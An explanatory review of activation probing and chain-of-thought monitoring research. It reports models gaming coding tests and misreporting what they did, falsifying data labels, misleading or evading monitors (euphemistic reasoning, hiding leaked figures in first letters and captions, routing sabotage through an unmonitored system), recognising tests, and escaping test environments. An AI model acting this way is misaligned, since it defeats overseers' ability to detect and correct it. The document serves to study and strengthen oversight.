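A model's answers show only the wording that affected them, so researchers examine its activations to find out what else it retains from a text. Activations are the numbers that make up the model's internal state at each layer and token. Researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from those numbers.

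### From texts to a probe's score

Most readers would take "Ann moved the meeting" and "The meeting was moved by Ann" as the same message, though the first is active and the second is passive. A researcher might want to know whether a model's activations preserve this difference in voice.

1. Collect a few thousand such pairs and label each sentence active or passive.
2. Run every sentence through the model and record its activations at one layer, for example at the last token.
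3. Train a probe to predict the labels from the activations, leaving the model itself unchanged.
4. Test the probe on pairs that it hasn't seen.

Half the sentences are passive, so the active/passive label has 1 bit of entropy. A probe that is right 95% of the time and gives each of its answers 95% probability has an average surprisal of 0.29 bits, so it recovers 0.71 bits. This is usable information, where the family of readers is the set of probes the researcher allows.

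A probe that accurately distinguishes passive from active sentences may be detecting length or the word "was", because English passives are usually longer than the matching active sentences and contain a form of "be". In either case the activations hold some information about the wording, but the researcher would have to vary these cues independently of voice before concluding that the model represents voice.

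### Control tasks

A flexible probe with plenty of training data may also learn much of the task itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give each word in the vocabulary a random label, so "Meeting" might always count as an adverb and "Tuesday" as a verb. The labels follow no linguistic rule, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. When selectivity is low, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, we can't tell whether the probe has found relevant structure in the activations.

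A control has to match the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a chain of thought would recover an answer when copied into another run. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Similarly, a researcher studying voice could rule out sentence length as a shortcut by shuffling labels among sentences of the same length.

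### How much information, and how hard it is to read

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the idea that a probe can reveal how much a model has added to a text. Let T be the text, R the activations that the model computes from it and Y the property. By the data processing inequality, R can't contain more information about Y than T does. If every text also produces different activations, an ideal reader could work back from R to T, so R can't contain less. It follows that

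I(Y;R) = I(Y;T).

A perfect probe would recover the full bit of information about voice from any model that gives each text its own activations, even an untrained one. Its score would only confirm that the voice of an English sentence can be identified from its wording, and would not measure anything about the model.

Pimentel and colleagues also reject the common preference for simple probes. Subtracting any probe's log loss from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the highest bound. On this view, there is no difference between the probe learning the task and the activations containing the answer.

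Pimentel and colleagues probed a multilingual version of BERT for the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object. In English, the relation had 4.48 bits of entropy, and the probe left 0.45 bits of uncertainty. A probe of fastText, which represents each word without its context, left 1.00 bit. BERT's gain of 0.55 bits, 12% of the total, was the largest in any of the 11 languages. For parts of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five languages. In Turkish, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.23 for fastText. But if BERT's activations identify each word, they must contain at least as much information about its part of speech as fastText does. The probes had too little data to extract all of it. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers needed a rigorous measure of how easy information is to extract, but didn't propose one.

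Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had proposed such a measure a month earlier. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender has the labels. The measure is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. One version works like this:

1. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without using the activations.
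2. Both sides train identical probes on the labels transmitted so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block, so each label costs its surprisal.
4. They retrain on everything transmitted and continue until no labels remain.

With n₁ labels in the first block and K possible labels, the total is

L = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|rᵢ),

where the sum covers the later labels and p comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks. A property that is easy to read has a short code because the probe becomes accurate after a few examples.

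Suppose that probes on two layers of a model are each trained on up to 1,000 sentences and both end up 98% accurate on voice. The probe on the first layer needs 100 examples to reach that accuracy, so encoding the labels takes one bit for each of the first 100 sentences and 0.141 bits for each of the other 900, or 227 bits in total. The probe on the second layer stays at chance until it has 800 examples, which brings its total to 828 bits. Voice is therefore much harder to read from the second layer, even though the final accuracy is the same.

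Voita and Titov compared real parts of speech with Hewitt and Liang's random labels, using ELMo, a 2018 language model whose layer 0 represents each word without context.

| Layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code, real labels | Code, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173,000 bits | 302,000 bits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96,000 bits | 515,000 bits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115,000 bits | 717,000 bits |

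Judged by code length, layer 0 seems to encode the real labels better than the random ones, which is more sensible than the opposite result given by accuracy. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy at layer 0 was higher for the random labels in eight, while code length was never shorter for them.

The random labels also provide information about wording, because predicting them correctly requires knowing exactly which word was in the text. The length of their code more than doubles between layer 0 and layer 2. The exact words are therefore harder to read from ELMo's deeper layers than from layer 0, although parts of speech are easier to read.

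This also exposes a weakness of control tasks, which are meant to measure only what the probe itself learns. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74% on random labels, only about 20 points below its score on real ones, although other tests had suggested that it was unusually selective. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that activations can't encode random labels. If activations identify every word, they give the probe all the information it needs to look up each word's label.

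### Different prompts, different activations

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different texts always produce different activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved this for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). "Injective" means that no two prompts give the same internal state at the last token.

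Nikolaou and colleagues' proof starts with the squared distance between the states that two different prompts produce, as a function of the model's weights. Because a transformer consists of smooth operations, this function is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set that random weights have probability 0 of falling in. They rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different states. They then show that the usual training steps don't move randomly initialised weights into the probability-0 set. The two states therefore differ with probability 1, although someone could still build an exception by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical starting values.

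Invertibility applies to sequences of tokens. Many of a transformer's components discard information about arbitrary numerical inputs, so *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) calls language models invertible only when the inputs are restricted to language.

The proof also treats activations as exact numbers, but computers round them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the state at one token is 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at the usual 16 bits each. The model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows nearly 17 bits per token. The possible prompts of 3,900 tokens therefore outnumber the possible states, so some of those prompts must produce the same state. Most possible prompts of that length are gibberish, so the limit probably matters little for ordinary text.

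Nikolaou and colleagues tested 100,000 prompts, which make about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that produced the same state. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each, for more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no matches. They also recovered the text from the states, using an algorithm that tries candidates for the first token until one produces the observed state, then does the same for the second, and so on. The algorithm needs the states at every position. With GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts without error, in 28 seconds on average.

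The activations of such a model should therefore keep all 3 bits of an office note's wording. If a probe finds the noun and the verb but not the optional "on", the activations still contain that word in a form that is hard to read.

### Whether the model uses what it keeps

Injectivity does not show how large the differences between states are or how much they affect the output. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states in the sample of 100,000 prompts were only 0.001 apart. Changing "starts" to "begins" might move a few activations by a similar amount and raise the probability of a reply from 90.00% to 90.01%. A model can be injective whether the wording of a prompt has almost no effect on its answers or affects every one of them.

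To test whether a model uses voice, a researcher could subtract its average activations for active sentences from those for passive ones, then add the difference while the model reads an active sentence. The researcher would then check whether the model's answer moves towards the one it gives for the passive version more than it does after a random change of the same size. This isolates voice, whereas Huang, Padó and Weeber copied the whole state from one wording of a policy statement to another, which tests all the differences between the wordings together.

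Neither outcome is conclusive. If the answer stays the same, the model may have a second copy of the information at another token or layer. If the answer changes, editing the activations may have given them values that no real sentence produces, so the effect may not occur in normal reading.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports interventions of this kind, run at Anthropic. The researchers trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference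 to the model's activations. At sufficient strength, the edit succeeded about half the time, and the new line usually ended in "mouse" or "house".

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description increased odd answers more than a random change did. This edit didn't mention odd numbers or any particular answer, so the result is better evidence that the model was using the information. Both edits altered meaning, but the same procedure could test wording if the researcher edited only the voice or the choice of synonym.

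### What a reader's brain keeps

Researchers can't record a person's internal state in nearly this much detail, but brain scans give some indication of how closely it follows the wording. *Modeling the Language Cortex with Form-Independent and Enriched Representations of Sentence Meaning* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether paraphrases that people never saw could predict their brain activity.

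1. They took existing fMRI scans, which track blood flow in the brain, of five people reading 627 sentences on concrete topics such as birds and professions.
2. Gemini wrote 70 paraphrases of each sentence.
3. A language model processed the paraphrases, and the researchers averaged its activations over between 5 and 70 of them.
4. They trained a linear model to predict activity in the brain's language areas from the average, and scored it by correlation on sentences it hadn't seen.

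Activations averaged over five paraphrases predicted activity less well than activations from the original sentence. Adding more paraphrases improved the predictions, but usually not enough to match the original. The average beat the original mainly when the activations came from stronger models, such as Gemma 3, and the sentences were rich in detail. The benefit was weaker in a second dataset, where another five people read 1,000 sentences of six words each.

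Averaging helps because the paraphrases share a meaning and differ in wording. If the effects of wording on the activations were independent across paraphrases, averaging 70 would shrink their typical size by a factor of √70, to about 12% of the original. The effects of any wording patterns that Gemini repeats in all its paraphrases would remain.

Saha and colleagues conclude that the brain's language areas hold highly abstract representations of meaning, along with a smaller part that depends on form, which the original sentence captures best. They found further support by having Gemini write paraphrases that added details a reader might infer, such as maple syrup in a sentence about pancakes. For the concrete sentences, even a few of these paraphrases predicted brain activity better than the original did.

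The study is good evidence that much of the measurable activity follows meaning, but weaker evidence that the brain discards wording. fMRI averages activity over several seconds, so it could miss a brief or fine-grained response to a particular word. The paraphrases were also imperfect. Gemini was instructed to write image captions, and it turned "Do any stand out in particular?" into "What's your primary focus in this shot?" Errors like this would make the original wording look more important than it is, particularly for the short sentences.

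We also can't subtract these results from the results on injectivity, because Nikolaou and colleagues had a model's exact activations, while Saha and colleagues had a blurred recording of part of the brain and did not ask the readers about wording. To compare people and models directly, researchers could show people a sentence, take it away and ask whether it was active or passive, then test a probe on the same sentences. If people were right 80% of the time and the probe 95%, Fano's inequality would imply that people kept at least 0.28 bits of information about whether the sentence was active or passive, and the model at least 0.71 bits.

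Even that wouldn't measure the reading gap, because the probe is trained on thousands of labelled examples and uses numbers that the model may never use. The model should also answer the question in words, under the same conditions as the people. The difference between the model's score and the probe's would show how much information about the wording the model holds but can't report.

### Describing activations in words

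A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a copy of the target model on about a million examples. The copy learned to answer questions about the target's instructions, classify texts, and predict the tokens before or after those that produced the activations. One test used models that gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internal state.

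Some information disappears before the oracle can say anything. To insert an activation v at a position where the oracle's own activation is h, Karvonen and colleagues compute

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖.

Dividing an activation v by its length ‖v‖ keeps only its direction, so the oracle cannot distinguish two activations that differ only in length.

More information can be lost between the activation and the oracle's answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, and describes blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle may also detect something that its answers don't show. On a test for flattery, one oracle was right only 50% of the time because it nearly always answered "No". Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, looked at the probabilities behind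 the answers and found an AUROC of 0.83. They improved the training, but even oracles trained further on narrow tasks did no better than simple linear probes. A probe is probably still the better tool for a question that a researcher can fix in advance, such as whether a sentence was active or passive.

An oracle may also add information of its own. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested a similar method on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly from the activations and 64% from the original text alone. The describing model could therefore be recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge. When it knew facts that the target model didn't, it often gave those facts as if they came from the activations. Recovering the text would show what the activations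 keep of the wording, but not what the target model does with that text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimate how much their descriptions lose by rebuilding the activations from them and comparing the results with the originals. The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for guessing the average activation every time. Their descriptions score 0.6 to 0.8. The score measures variance rather than bits, and a small part of the variance can hold a distinction that matters. If voice accounted for a thousandth of the variance, a description could omit it and still score 0.8.

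The losses probably affect wording more than theme. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the second model relies mainly on their meaning. The descriptions sometimes quote the original text exactly, but their claims about themes are more reliable than their claims about details. One description of a text on Korean historical records correctly gave the subject but named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

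Descriptions of a model's internal state can reveal things that its text leaves out. In 7 of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, they suggested in more than 5% of transcripts that the model recognised it was being tested, although it never wrote this. They can also miss things the model does write. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 wrote that it might be in a test more often than the descriptions indicated. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even the descriptions of tokens right beside the written remark didn't mention a test.

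## What the measures allow an overseer to conclude

An overseer who reads a model's reasoning usually wants to answer one question about its behaviour, such as whether its code solves a problem or merely passes the tests. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) work out how much the reasoning can help answer such a question and why real monitors fall short of that limit.

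### How much reading can add

They compare two ideal monitors. One sees only the prompt, X, and the other also sees the chain of thought, Z. Both try to predict a property, Y, of the model's final output, O. The accuracy gained by reading, δ, satisfies

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X)),

where I(Y;Z|X) is the information the chain of thought carries about the property once the monitor knows the prompt. The formula requires nats, the unit that natural logarithms give, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

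If a chain of thought carries 0.02 bits (0.0139 nats) of information about whether the model cheated, the formula gives a maximum gain of √(2 × 0.0139) = 0.167, or about 17 percentage points.

A tighter argument halves this limit. Reading any one chain of thought can't raise the monitor's chance of being right by more than the distance between its forecasts before and after reading. For a yes-or-no question, this distance is the change in the probability of "yes". Pinsker's inequality limits the distance to √(D/2), where D is the relative entropy, the extra average surprisal, in nats, of someone who keeps the old forecast when the new one is correct. Over all chains of thought, D averages I(Y;Z|X), so the average gain is at most √(I/2), or 8.3 points for 0.02 bits. A yes-or-no question with even odds comes very close to this limit, since 0.02 bits can raise accuracy from 50% to 58.3%.

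Two readers of the same text can differ in accuracy by the full 17 points. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues prove a second bound of the same form, in which I is replaced by a real monitor's average extra surprisal compared with an ideal one. Suppose "yes" is correct 58.3% of the time, and the ideal monitor always gives it that probability while the real monitor always gives it 49.9%. The ideal monitor answers "yes" and is right 58.3% of the time, while the real monitor answers "no" and is right 41.7% of the time. Their accuracies differ by almost 17 points, although the real monitor's average extra surprisal is only about 0.02 bits.

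Small numbers of bits matter even more when misbehaviour is rare, but accuracy doesn't show this. If a model cheats on 1% of its tasks, a monitor that always answers "no" is 99% accurate, so even a text that revealed every case of cheating could raise accuracy by only 1 percentage point. The total uncertainty about whether the model cheated is 0.081 bits per task, so a text that provides 0.02 bits removes about a quarter of it. That would be enough to catch 29% of the cheating with no false alarms, for example if the model openly admitted to 29% of its cheating.

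A chain of thought can also reveal a lot about the output and nothing about the property that matters. Because the property depends only on the prompt and the output,

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X).

Suppose a model writes the office notes and uses its chain of thought to work out the day of each meeting. The reasoning carries 2 bits about the note. If the model also slips a confidential figure into some notes without mentioning it in its reasoning, the reasoning may carry no information about the leak. The paraphrase-and-retrain tests give evidence about the left side of the equation, because they measure how the text affects the model's answers. An overseer who wants to catch leaks needs to know the first term on the right.

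The theory covers only properties of the output. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues are unsure whether it extends to properties of the model itself, such as whether the model detects that it is being tested. The theory also doesn't capture one of the main practical reasons for reading a chain of thought, which is that evidence may be easier to find there than in the output.

### Misinterpreting the text and misjudging the act

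A monitor has to work out from the reasoning what the model will do, then decide whether that counts as misbehaviour. Let π be the model's real distribution of outputs and q the monitor's forecast of them. Let g be the correct judgment of an output and v the monitor's judgment. The monitor's shortfall from the ideal is then at most

average D(π‖q) + average D(g‖v).

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues call the first term the information gap and the second the elicitation error. Suppose a model writes "I'll handle the checks the usual way", and the usual way is to copy the expected answers into the code. A monitor has misinterpreted the text if it expects an honest solution, and has misjudged the act if it foresees the copied answers but considers them normal programming.

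They expect misjudgment to dominate in current models, because these models have shown little ability to hide reasoning in innocent-looking text. Many known failures are also misjudgments, such as when monitors accept a misleading excuse or obey instructions planted in the text they read.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports similar evidence from a much stronger model. When Astra used a workaround to cheat a coding test, it often described the workaround as ordinary code organisation. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, more often wrote openly that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI attributes Astra's lower score on short chains of thought in these tests mostly to the monitor's threshold for what counted as cheating, and partly to Astra's mildly euphemistic wording. Euphemism makes the two kinds of error harder to tell apart, because a monitor may misunderstand it or may understand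 it and be too lenient.

Neither kind of error covers evidence that is missing from the text. Missing evidence is a simpler problem, and it causes most of Astra's overall decline. Astra's chains of thought are shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs.

| Problem | What OpenAI found with Astra | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The text lacks the evidence | Shorter and emptier chains of thought | Train for more informative reasoning, or read the actions too |
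| The monitor misinterprets the text | No sign of reasoning hidden in unrelated text | Use a monitor that predicts the model better |
| The monitor misjudges the act | Cheating accepted as ordinary programming | Use a stronger monitor, more time or a clearer definition |

### A copy of the model as its reader

If the monitor is a copy of the model, its forecast of the model's outputs is right by construction and the information gap is zero. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues use this to explain a 2025 result by Stickland and Korbak, who found that a model trained to hide its reasoning was its own best monitor.

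It is harder to trust the copy, because it may understand the text but not report what it understood. The formula would count this as an elicitation error. Astra's system card includes a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in 36 of 100. But when Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated false claims to a human or withheld corrections. A copy of a model that behaves this way would be least reliable in the cases an overseer most needs to know about.

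An overseer could use the copy's understanding without asking for its opinion. The overseer would give the copy the prompt and the chain of thought, have it continue from there many times, and have a different model judge the continuations. This works only if the copy continues as the original would, and a copy that recognised the test might not.

### A trusted model that reads for a person

Developers more commonly use a different model as the monitor, often one that is less capable but that they have more reason to trust. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o check the reasoning of OpenAI's more capable o3-mini for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how developers measure success. GPT-4o was an effective monitor, and reading the reasoning could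 work far better than watching actions and outputs alone.

OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor Astra, with tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues. In the first type of test, researchers add something to the task, such as a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the addition changed the answer. In the second, only a few methods can solve the problem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In the third, the monitor predicts a property of the output that researchers can check, such as whether the code cheats.

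The score, called g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that always answers "no" therefore scores zero, however rare misbehaviour is. Monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. But Astra scored below GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths.

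In one health test, the added information changed Astra's answers overall, but the rationale in its chain of thought appeared independent of that information, so a monitor that was better at reading the reasoning might not have helped. Astra's final answers cited the added information more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so a monitor that could see the answers had better evidence.

A model can score higher without being more open. In a test that involved leaking confidential figures, monitors that saw only actions caught Astra more often than GPT-5.6 Sol because Astra used conspicuous encoded comments. GPT-5.6 Sol hid the same figures more subtly, for example in the first letters of lines and in image captions.

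A trusted monitor can recover information that a person would miss through lack of time, expertise or memory. But the person must still trust the monitor's judgment, which can be wrong, as OpenAI's sabotage tests show. OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a simulated copy of the company's systems without alerting the monitors. A sensitive monitor designed for the test, which could see both Astra's reasoning and its actions, caught nearly every attempt. In one attempt that it missed, Astra began sending requests to an unmonitored system. Astra had described these requests as a small, permitted test alongside real work. OpenAI's regular monitoring system also sometimes gave an incident too low a priority to page the security team, so a person might not see a warning in time.

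Checking the monitor requires cases with known answers, such as misbehaviour planted for the test. If the monitor catches all 100 planted cases, its true miss rate on similar cases could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Real misbehaviour may also differ from the planted kind, and the known answers can be doubtful. When OpenAI's researchers read the apparent misses in one test, most were disagreements between the monitor and the grader, for example over which file operation needed the user's consent.

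If a monitor detects something in the wording that a person can't see, it also has to explain the finding in words the person can follow. The person and the monitor may read that explanation differently too.

### Training reasoning to stay informative

Learning from human writing doesn't necessarily teach models to write clearly. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) finds that features associated with reading difficulty, such as verbs made from nouns, are more common in the writing of many recent models than in comparable human text.

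Anwar, Bakker and colleagues tested whether training can keep a chain of thought useful to a monitor. They trained small Qwen models (about 7 billion parameters) on three kinds of task, each with a loophole. In the mathematics task, for example, any negative answer earned full marks. The monitor was another small Qwen model.

The models learned to mislead the monitor on mathematics and on translating theorems into formal code, even without a reward for fooling it. They wrote what looked like honest reasoning, including correct steps, then submitted an answer that used the loophole. Rewarding them when the monitor saw no cheating made this worse on all three tasks.

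The proposed remedy is a reward for reasoning that makes the output more predictable. The researchers have the model produce K = 16 chains of thought for each prompt. For an output o and its own chain of thought z, the estimate is

Î = log π(o|z,x) − log [(1/K) Σ π(o|zₖ,x)],

where x is the prompt and the sum runs over all 16. If the output has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.3 on average after all 16, the estimate is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. With 16 chains of thought, it can't exceed 4 bits.

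This reward kept the monitor's accuracy high on the coding and mathematics tasks and largely prevented cheating there. It reduced cheating on the theorem task but didn't eliminate it. A judge model scored the final chains of thought from 0 to 4 for how fully they covered the steps to the answer.

| Reward during training | Coding | Mathematics | Theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
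| Task and monitor's approval | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Both, plus information about the output | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Legibility scores were between 3.9 and 4.0 in every case, including the misleading ones. Coverage on mathematics rose from 2.13 to 3.27 when the researchers rewarded the model for winning the monitor's approval, even though the monitor became less accurate. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that reasoning reveals what the model did just because it looks clear and complete.

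The information reward uses the model's own probabilities, so a private code that only the model understood would earn as much as plain English. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues found that private codes did not generally arise, but accept that they could.

They also told a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, that the grader favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of chains of thought containing at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%, and the information estimate rose by about a quarter. A judge model identified deliberate gaming in about 1% of cases, and the researchers consider the effect small. The amount of copying suggests that the reward is easier to influence than the 1% figure implies.

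Another version of the training rewards a chain of thought when a fixed monitor reaches the right conclusion from it. The monitor could be a weaker model if developers wanted reasoning that weaker readers can follow. But this version requires the right answer for every training example, which developers often won't have for the behaviour they most want to detect. The information reward doesn't require these answers, and it led to almost the same final monitor accuracy on coding and mathematics.

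### Whether oversight can depend on reading

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known case for overseeing models by reading their reasoning. More than 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and safety organisations wrote it, and they describe this approach as a promising but fragile opportunity.

In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) gives two reasons why chain-of-thought monitoring works. Transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, because they can do only so much computation before each token. Models also have difficulty keeping information out of their reasoning, even when told to.

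An incident in July 2026 supports this position. Several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*). *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) cites the same incident in arguing that AI companies must not trade scrutability for capability.

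Both of Korbak's reasons are weaker for Astra. OpenAI's earlier paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported a reassuring result. Its tests give a model a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the chain of thought ran to roughly 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 obeyed the instruction in only 1.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, but Astra did so in 60.9%. When asked a trivia question and told to think about anything else, Astra described sunlight on a desk and then answered correctly.

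Still, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could use unrelated text to hide the reasoning it needed for a hard task. The trivia question probably required recall more than reasoning. Reading a model's text therefore seems useful for catching misbehaviour that takes several difficult steps, but less useful for catching anything the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) explains why the company made monitoring models' reasoning its main bet for checking how training generalises. If developers reward only the results, a model has no direct incentive to hide its intentions in its reasoning. In experiments by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, however, models' reasoning became misleading on two tasks even though only the results counted. Those experiments used small models and deliberately planted loopholes, so the same may not hold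 for OpenAI's training. Pachocki also says that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on this monitoring, partly because models now mix private reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise.

Mickens (2026), in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, objects to making safeguards depend on language at all. A model computes with numbers and translates to and from language only at its input and output, so its words may never represent its computation accurately. If such a mismatch is always possible, no safeguard based on reading can be completely sound. The objection covers chains of thought and also probes for concepts that people define in words.

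The alternative is to restrict what a model can affect, whatever it writes. Mickens recommends taint tracking, which labels all data a model produces and follows it through a computer system. Administrators decide in advance which parts of the system that data must never influence. If the office's door locks are on that list, a note can't open a door, whether the instruction is written in plain English or encoded in the choice between "starts" and "begins". Mickens argues that this and other kinds of isolation would have mitigated recent incidents in which leading models escaped their test environments.

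That is a strong argument for not relying on reading alone, though Mickens presents isolation as a minimum safeguard to use alongside monitoring, not as a replacement for it. Isolation gives little protection when the harm passes through a channel the model is supposed to use. A research assistant must be able to influence research, so a rule about data flow won't distinguish an honest mistake from deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's system card gives this as a case where the model's actions alone may not show which occurred and its reasoning could help. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, Korbak wrote in September 2026 that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

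The measurements affect what evidence a safety case needs, but they can't settle how much weight to put on reading or isolation. A case based on reading needs evidence that the relevant information reaches the text, and separate evidence that the monitor can use it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) adds that for agents, the links from reasoning to action and from action to monitoring have their own limits. A case based on isolation needs evidence that the barriers work and that the harm in question can't occur without crossing them.

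### Reasoning that never becomes text

In his 2025 talk, Korbak called a move to models that reason without text "probably most worrying" of the threats to monitoring. On 1 September 2026, The Information first reported, in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, that Astra used recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, which is a step in this direction.

A looped transformer passes each token through some of its layers several times before choosing the next token, whereas an ordinary transformer uses each layer once. For example, a 60-layer model that runs 20 of its layers three times does 100 layers' worth of computation per token. Kahn explains that the intermediate results go back into the network as numbers and never appear in the written reasoning.

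Looping doesn't stop a model from writing a chain of thought. Raschka, analyzing the reports, points out that looping adds hidden computation before each token, much as a larger model would, and may reduce the number of reasoning tokens the model needs. In response to the report, Pachocki said that OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. OpenAI is also "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought.

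Critics were more concerned about what might follow. In a TechCrunch report reposted on Slashdot as *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), Buck Shlegeris of the safety organisation Redwood Research said he didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but he worried that OpenAI could greatly increase the number of loops. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt feared that models might eventually do almost all their reasoning this way.

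None of the text-based measures covers reasoning that leaves no trace in the chain of thought. If a decision is missing from the text in this way, I(Y;Z|X) is zero and even an ideal monitor gains nothing by reading. The gap between two readers is also zero, because neither learns anything about the decision. A paraphrase test would also show no difference, because the text has no information about the decision for rewording to remove. Probes and activation oracles could help because they examine the model's activations directly, and Pachocki hopes to combine them with reading the chain of thought, but they have the losses and blind spots described earlier.

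Researchers can estimate how much step-by-step computation a model can do without putting any of it into words. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops a proxy for this that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2026. Like wording information, the proxy measures capacity and doesn't show what the model uses it for.

A more direct test prevents the model from writing any reasoning and records which tasks it can still complete. OpenAI found that Astra could do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggested that the length of tasks models can complete this way may have increased about tenfold, measured by how long the tasks take people. OpenAI says it won't accept further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo notes that it hasn't explained how it would define that limit. Performance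 without written reasoning would be a reasonable basis for it, because it shows which harmful tasks a model could complete without writing any reasoning for a monitor to read.
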